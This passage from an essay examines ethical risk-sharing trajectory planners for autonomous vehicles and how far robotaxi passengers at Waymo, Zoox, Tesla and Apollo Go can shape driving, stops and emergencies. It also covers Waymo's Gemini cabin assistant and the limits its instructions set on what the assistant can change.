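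*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that explicitly divides risk among people. For each trajectory, it estimates each person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. The harm estimate depends on how abruptly a collision would change the person's speed, not on age or sex. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6.

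The planner combines five principles:

- **Total risk:** keep the average risk to everyone low.
- **Equality:** keep the differences between people's risks small.
- **Worst case:** keep the greatest possible harm low, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give somewhat less weight to risks that people bring on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.
- **Maximum risk:** reject any trajectory above a fixed level of risk if a safer one is available.

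In one of the paper's examples, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the maximum, so the car stays behind them.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, and there were too few accidents to say much about actual injuries.

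The principles can also conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 1 in a million and the cyclist 4 in a million, while another gives each of them 5 in a million. With equal weights, the average risk plus the difference between the two risks is 5.5 in a million for the first trajectory and 5 in a million for the second. If the possible harm, travel time and comfort are the same, the planner will choose the second trajectory, which is worse for both people. A planner should reject any option that is riskier for everyone than another option before it compares how equally the risks are shared. Other critics have argued that Geisslinger and colleagues took some of their principles out of context and didn't explain how to resolve such conflicts.

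Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate correctly that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver can't tell what the car will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimate each risk twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once using the other road user's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic planner minimises the first estimate, an altruistic one minimises the second, and a collective one minimises the average of the two.

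In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, while raising the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it shifted so much risk onto the car. In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car well, and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because good models of how people predict a self-driving car don't yet exist. The other vehicles also never reacted.

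Official guidelines don't specify how to weigh one person's risk against another's, such as how much extra risk a passenger should accept to give a cyclist another half metre. Germany's commission calls for balancing risks. The European expert group recommends shared ethical principles and recommends that pedestrians and cyclists be protected about as well as other road users. A United Nations framework requires that automated vehicles cause no "non-tolerable risk". Its guidelines also compare them with a competent and careful human driver, but mainly in situations such as sudden braking ahead, where avoiding a crash is good for everyone.

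Geisslinger and colleagues would leave the weights to a consensus among all road users, but they also want to allow for individual choice. That seems a mistake for the weights that divide risk between people, because a buyer who set them would be deciding how much danger strangers face. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many buyers would protect themselves. A public authority could set those weights for every car and let passengers choose among the trajectories that remain. Buyers might object to this less than the surveys suggest, because a rise of about 8% in an already small risk is very different from a car programmed to kill its passenger, but none of the six surveys covered a trade like that.

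## What cars on the road do now

In 2026, robotaxi passengers can usually set the temperature, the music and the destination, but the company decides how the car drives, and passengers can't yet choose among safe trajectories. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is by far the larger of the two main rivals in San Francisco. It had nearly 4,000 vehicles in September 2026, while Amazon's Zoox had about 100, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

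A company can avoid most questions about what driving style a passenger wants by using the same style for everyone. Tesla does this in its robotaxis, but lets owners of its cars choose between driving profiles. The robotaxi companies also accept a few fixed requests, such as "pull over", and employ support staff who speak to passengers when something seems wrong.

### One style for every rider

In its *Fully autonomous FAQs*, Waymo describes its driving system as "cautious and defensive" and warns riders that they may notice more sudden braking than they are used to. A defensive default is a sensible guess, since the students in Basu and colleagues' simulator preferred, on average, a more defensive style than their own. But a car can be cautious towards other road users and still be uncomfortable to ride in. A passenger trying to read might prefer a car that brakes earlier and more gently,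 even if the trip takes longer.

The companies' instructions to riders show what people can change. Waymo's *In-car features* allows riders to change cabin settings and end a ride early, but prohibits using any other controls. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describes a four-seat vehicle in which passengers face each other. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) covers a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

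| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination during the ride | Rider can change it in the app | No instructions for changing it | Rider can change it in the app |
| Drop-off point | Rider can adjust it on a map | Fixed points in Las Vegas | Rider enters a destination in the service area |
| Ending the ride early | Button in the app or on the screen | Button on the screen, then a call from support staff | Buttons on the screen, in the app and overhead |
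| Cabin | Temperature, legroom, windows, audio | Temperature, music | Temperature, seats, windows, lights, media |
| Driving style | No control listed | No control listed | No control listed |

Zoox offers the fewest destinations. The travel site Upgraded Points counted 15 pickup and drop-off points in Las Vegas in mid-May 2026. With so few options, the company has little need to work out exactly where to drop a passenger off, though many passengers would presumably prefer to get out somewhere else. Riders have more choice inside the vehicle, where Amazon says each seat has its own climate controls.

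Waymo's software also chooses the route. It may take a longer one, for instance to avoid a busy junction, but this doesn't raise the fare, which Waymo bases on the most direct route. Riders can't ask for a particular road. The closest they can come is to add stops, and a trip can have up to four, according to Waymo's *At a glance*.

One setting lets a rider's preference affect where the car goes. Waymo's *Accessibility features* lists an option called "Minimize walking time", which makes the car pull up on the rider's side of the street. If the car has to drive round the block to do this, the ride takes longer but the rider walks less. Any rider can turn the option on, and Waymo doesn't have to infer the preference from how they behave.

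The United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU) reports in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* that passengers in Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, can adjust the seat massage, temperature, windows and music by voice. In an earlier trial in the city of Changsha, riders chose from close to 100 locations and could not change their destination on the way, according to Gasgoo's *Baidu Apollo Robotaxi deployed in Changsha offers “considerate” riding experience*. That trial still had a safety driver in the front, so its rules may differ from those of the present service.

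### What Waymo's assistant can change

On 29 July 2026, Waymo announced that riders in its new Ojai vehicles would be able to talk to Gemini, Google's AI model (Li, 2026, *Gemini comes to Waymo for assistance and cabin controls*). The rider presses an icon on the screen and can then ask for a different temperature, the history of a monument or the nearest good coffee shop.

The assistant has almost no influence on the driving. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) says that riders can ask it to pull over, but that it doesn't otherwise control the vehicle's movement or route. It has no access to real-time driving data, so it could not explain why the car is still behind a lorry. Google repeated in August that Gemini works entirely independently of the driving software (*Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles*, 2026).

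In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, Wong describes finding an earlier version of the assistant's instructions in the code of Waymo's app before the launch. The instructions run to more than 1,200 lines and include rules for unclear requests. If a rider makes a vague remark about comfort, such as that the car is "a bit stuffy", the assistant should ask whether to adjust the temperature or the fan. If a remark clearly points to one action, the assistant should take that action and confirm it. If the rider wants something changed that the assistant can't control, it should direct them to the right button. When it can't make out what a rider said, it should offer its best guess as a yes-or-no question.

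This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about what someone wants, but it applies only to things like fans and lights. If a rider who is running late asks the car to go faster, the assistant must, under its instructions, refuse, explain that it can't control the vehicle's speed, and perhaps offer to check the arrival time. It must respond the same way to requests for a different path or driving style. Asking a rider about the fan is of little use, because a wrong guess is easy to tolerate and reverse. Asking about driving style could be much more useful, but no part of the car would use the answer.

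The early instructions also prevented the assistant from stopping the car. A rider who wanted to get out had to use a button on the screen or change the drop-off point in the app. The version Waymo released accepts a spoken request to pull over, so the company changed at least one rule and may have changed others.

Pulling over is a good first command to allow, because passengers soon notice if the assistant has misheard them and can cancel while the car looks for a safe spot. If the assistant misheard something as "go faster", the passenger might never connect the rougher ride with what they said. Research systems such as Talk2Drive have passed requests like "go faster" to the driving software, but with a person at the wheel who could take over.

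### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. According to its manual, as reported in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, users could choose between profiles called Chill, Standard and Hurry, and set how far the car could exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. In October 2025, Tesla added one profile slower than Chill and one faster than Hurry, which Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode* identifies as Sloth and Mad Max.

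Tesla released Mad Max in a software update on 16 October and, in its release notes, promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla had tried a mode with the same name in 2018 and dropped it after a public outcry.

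With a profile, the car doesn't have to infer from someone's behaviour that they are in a hurry. But each profile combines several preferences. Someone who wants to arrive sooner but is prone to carsickness might like Mad Max's speed and hate its lane changes. The separate speed setting helps a little if it works independently of the profile, because this person could choose Chill and raise the speed. Profiles can also become outdated. If an owner selects Hurry on a bad morning and forgets to change it back, the car will still drive as if they were in a hurry a month later.

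Speeding often saves a person in a hurry little time. Over ten miles, driving at 75 miles per hour instead of the 65 limit saves about 74 seconds, and the car has a third more energy to lose in a crash.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was already investigating Full Self-Driving when Mad Max came out. The investigation, opened earlier that month, covered 2.9 million Teslas and 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). After drivers wrote on social media that cars in Mad Max mode could exceed posted speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information.

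NHTSA said only that it was gathering information, though some headlines described this as an investigation of Mad Max. The 58 reports predate the release, so they are evidence about Full Self-Driving in general and can't show whether the new profile made it more dangerous.

NHTSA also said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. On this view, a Tesla owner who picks the fastest profile is responsible for what the car does. That arrangement can't apply in a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. This may be part of why Tesla's guide for riders lists no profiles, although Tesla owners have had them for years.

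In 2025, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto introduced driver assistance in China that accepts spoken driving commands, such as a request to speed up or pull over. A command can apply to one stretch of road, unlike a driving profile, which stays on until somebody changes it. The system still depends on a driver who is watching the road and can cancel a request that the car has misunderstood.

### Takeovers and comments

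People who supervise a car also give evidence of what they want, without meaning to, when they take over because they dislike what it is doing. Robotaxi passengers don't give this evidence, because a Cybercab has no controls to take over and Waymo forbids riders to touch the steering wheel or pedals.

Waymo's staff regularly review riders' comments, and for some trips the company asks a question on the screen or the rider's phone, according to Waymo's *Feedback*. Waymo's *Hailing your trip* lists driving behaviour, routing and pickup among the topics the company likes to hear about. Zoox asks riders to rate each ride in its app.

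Waymo describes this feedback as a way to improve the service, but doesn't mention adjusting the driving for the person who wrote the comment. Pooled comments can reveal a fault that annoys nearly everyone, such as needless braking at a particular junction, but they are much less useful when passengers want different things. If most of them want the car to overtake sooner and the rest are glad that it doesn't, whatever the company chooses will disappoint one group.

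Storing a personal driving style would not be difficult. Tesla's *Robotaxi* explains that the company saves a rider's climate and media settings and applies them to later trips. Tesla also carries over "certain driver profile settings" for Tesla owners, though *Robotaxi* doesn't specify which. The early instructions for Waymo's assistant included the number of trips the rider had taken, which was 732 for Wong. Over that many trips, Waymo could have asked Wong many questions about driving style.

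The rider guides and help pages from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla don't describe any software that, like Mo and colleagues' simulated planner, keeps explicit probabilities for what a passenger wants from the driving. This is weak evidence that no such software exists, because companies don't explain their planners in rider instructions. But a robotaxi that drives the same way for every passenger would have little use for those probabilities.

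### Sleeping passengers

A robotaxi has no driver to shout or shake a sleeping passenger awake. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, July 2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried several times to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip had ended, firefighters opened the door and asked whether he was all right. Transport Topics also ran the story, as *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

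Waymo's remote assistants can look at a passenger through a camera, but if the passenger doesn't answer them, company rules often require them to call for help. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and city officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. When the assistants can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to the hospital.

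The assistants may still be right to call, despite that figure. If 3 passengers in 100 need an ambulance, calling is the better choice as long as missing one real emergency is more than 32 times as bad as sending one crew unnecessarily, and most people would probably say it is. The problem is that the city provides the crew, while the passenger and the company get the benefit. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service, told Austin's city council in April that the calls are "very resource-heavy".

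A sensor that detected breathing would help show whether a passenger is ill. It could not show what a passenger who is only asleep would want, but the company could ask people who book late-night rides whether, if they fall asleep, they would like the car to turn up the music, phone a friend or wait ten minutes. Their answers might give the assistant something better to try first, though a passenger who may be seriously ill would still need a 911 call.

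Waymo responded that it has "robust systems and trained professionals" to support riders. David Margines, its director of product management, argued that its cars can be safer in an emergency than an ordinary taxi, because a taxi driver may not know what to do. An incident in December 2025 gives his argument some support. A woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called to check on her and then contacted 911. Kasendar, who paid only the original $8 fare, said the experience had made him more likely to use Waymo.

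### Wrong stops and stuck passengers

Waymo's cars choose the pickup and drop-off spots they can navigate best, and the company warns riders that they may have to walk a little at either end. Riders can move the spot on a map, but the car may still stop somewhere else. The company has in effect decided how much walking is acceptable in exchange for an easier stop, though a passenger with a heavy suitcase or a bad knee may want to walk less.

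Some bad drop-offs are not caused by unclear preferences. In Dallas, a Tesla robotaxi tried to drop a passenger off 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. Support staff needed several minutes to direct the car to the right place, and one of them asked the passenger whether he could change the destination on the screen himself. InsideEVs describes another Tesla robotaxi that kept driving round a car park, and the passenger called support on the sixth loop. Both passengers had already told the car where they wanted to go, but a quicker way to report that it was going wrong would have helped them.

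Passengers may also be unable to object to the car's plan because they don't know what it is. A blind Zoox user wrote on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, that a sighted person had set the destination and "we didn't know where we were going". The user asked for a way to check and change the destination in the app.

The most important request is to stop the car, and the companies handle it differently. When a Zoox passenger presses "Pull Over", support staff speak to the passenger to confirm the request, and the vehicle then stops at the earliest safe opportunity. Staff also help to open the doors. Confirming the request catches accidental presses but delays the stop. In an emergency, passengers who can't reach support can open the doors with manual handles.

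Tesla gives Cybercab riders several ways to stop, which take different amounts of effort. Touching "Pull Over" makes the car look for a place at the side of the road. The overhead Stop button, which is for emergencies, also requests a pullover and connects the rider to support. Pulling the door lever all the way up makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at motorway speeds it may pull over instead. A light pull on the lever does nothing during the ride. Requiring a full pull is a sensible way to deal with an ambiguous signal, because few people would pull the lever that far by accident. A full pull can also be dangerous, and Tesla warns riders not to use it unless they are in immediate danger.

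The car can also stop when the passenger wants to keep going. Waymo programs its cars to pull over, or even stop in the road, if they calculate that this is safest, and asks riders to stay inside and contact support.

That advice only works if somebody answers. When Apollo Go robotaxis broke down in the Chinese city of Wuhan, a passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of an elevated ring road, with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that his calls from the car's screen kept disconnecting. When he reached customer service on another number, they promised to send a specialist. After waiting almost an hour, he called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver and escorted him off the road. It was clear what Lu wanted, but he still had to wait for help.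 Support staff can step in when a car misunderstands one passenger, but a fault that stops many cars also makes many passengers call at once.

### Is one style good enough?

Other road users benefit when every car in a fleet drives the same way. A cyclist who has met a few dozen Waymos has some idea of what the next one will do, but would find it harder to predict if each car drove to suit its passenger. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, a car could safely take a narrower gap when other drivers could predict it well, so predictability may even save the passenger time.

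A single driving style is also easier to test. Suppose a company wants to show that a certain kind of crash happens less than once in a million miles. If crashes are independent, it needs about three million miles without one to be 95% confident. With five driving profiles, it would need that distance for each, or 15 million miles. The real difference would be smaller, since the profiles would share most of their software and the company could do much of the testing in simulation. But a slider with a continuous range of settings would make it hard to decide which settings to test.

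Legal responsibility is also simpler for robotaxis because no human is driving. A company that offered a faster mode could not shift responsibility to its customers as easily as NHTSA's statement places it on Tesla owners. If a robotaxi crashed in that mode, the company would have to explain why it had sold a less cautious ride.

Passengers sharing a car may want it to drive differently, a problem that private cars mostly avoid. Zoox can give each seat its own temperature, but all four passengers feel the same braking. If one is late and another is carsick, the company has to decide whose needs to put first.

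Privacy is a good reason not to infer preferences from passengers' behaviour. A car that learned from faces or voices would need to record them, and passengers already have reason to wonder who is watching. In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, Neuman (2026) reported that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police while two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. The case shows that information from a robotaxi can be used against its passengers, even if many people would approve of Waymo's decision. This concern hardly applies to a button marked "gentler ride", which needs no camera.

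The main argument against a single style is that it still favours some passengers over others. Waymo's engineers had to decide how much sudden braking to accept for the sake of caution, and their decision applies both to the passenger with a plane to catch and to the one who feels sick. In the earlier lorry example, a two-way setting that passengers get right 90% of the time would raise the average score from 1 to 5.7. A fixed style does less harm to the average score on roads where one manoeuvre often suits everyone.

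Companies may also struggle to notice that loss. Passengers who dislike the driving can take another taxi next time without explaining why. Those who stay mind it least, so their ratings will make the standard style look better than it is.

A company could keep most of the benefits of a fixed style while adding one gentler mode that brakes earlier, corners more slowly and keeps at least the same distance from everyone outside the car. The mode would still need testing, because a slower car can provoke other drivers into risky overtaking, but adding one mode is far less work than adding a slider. The rider could choose it before setting off, just as Waymo's riders already choose to walk less. A faster mode is harder to justify, because it would also increase the risk to people outside the car.
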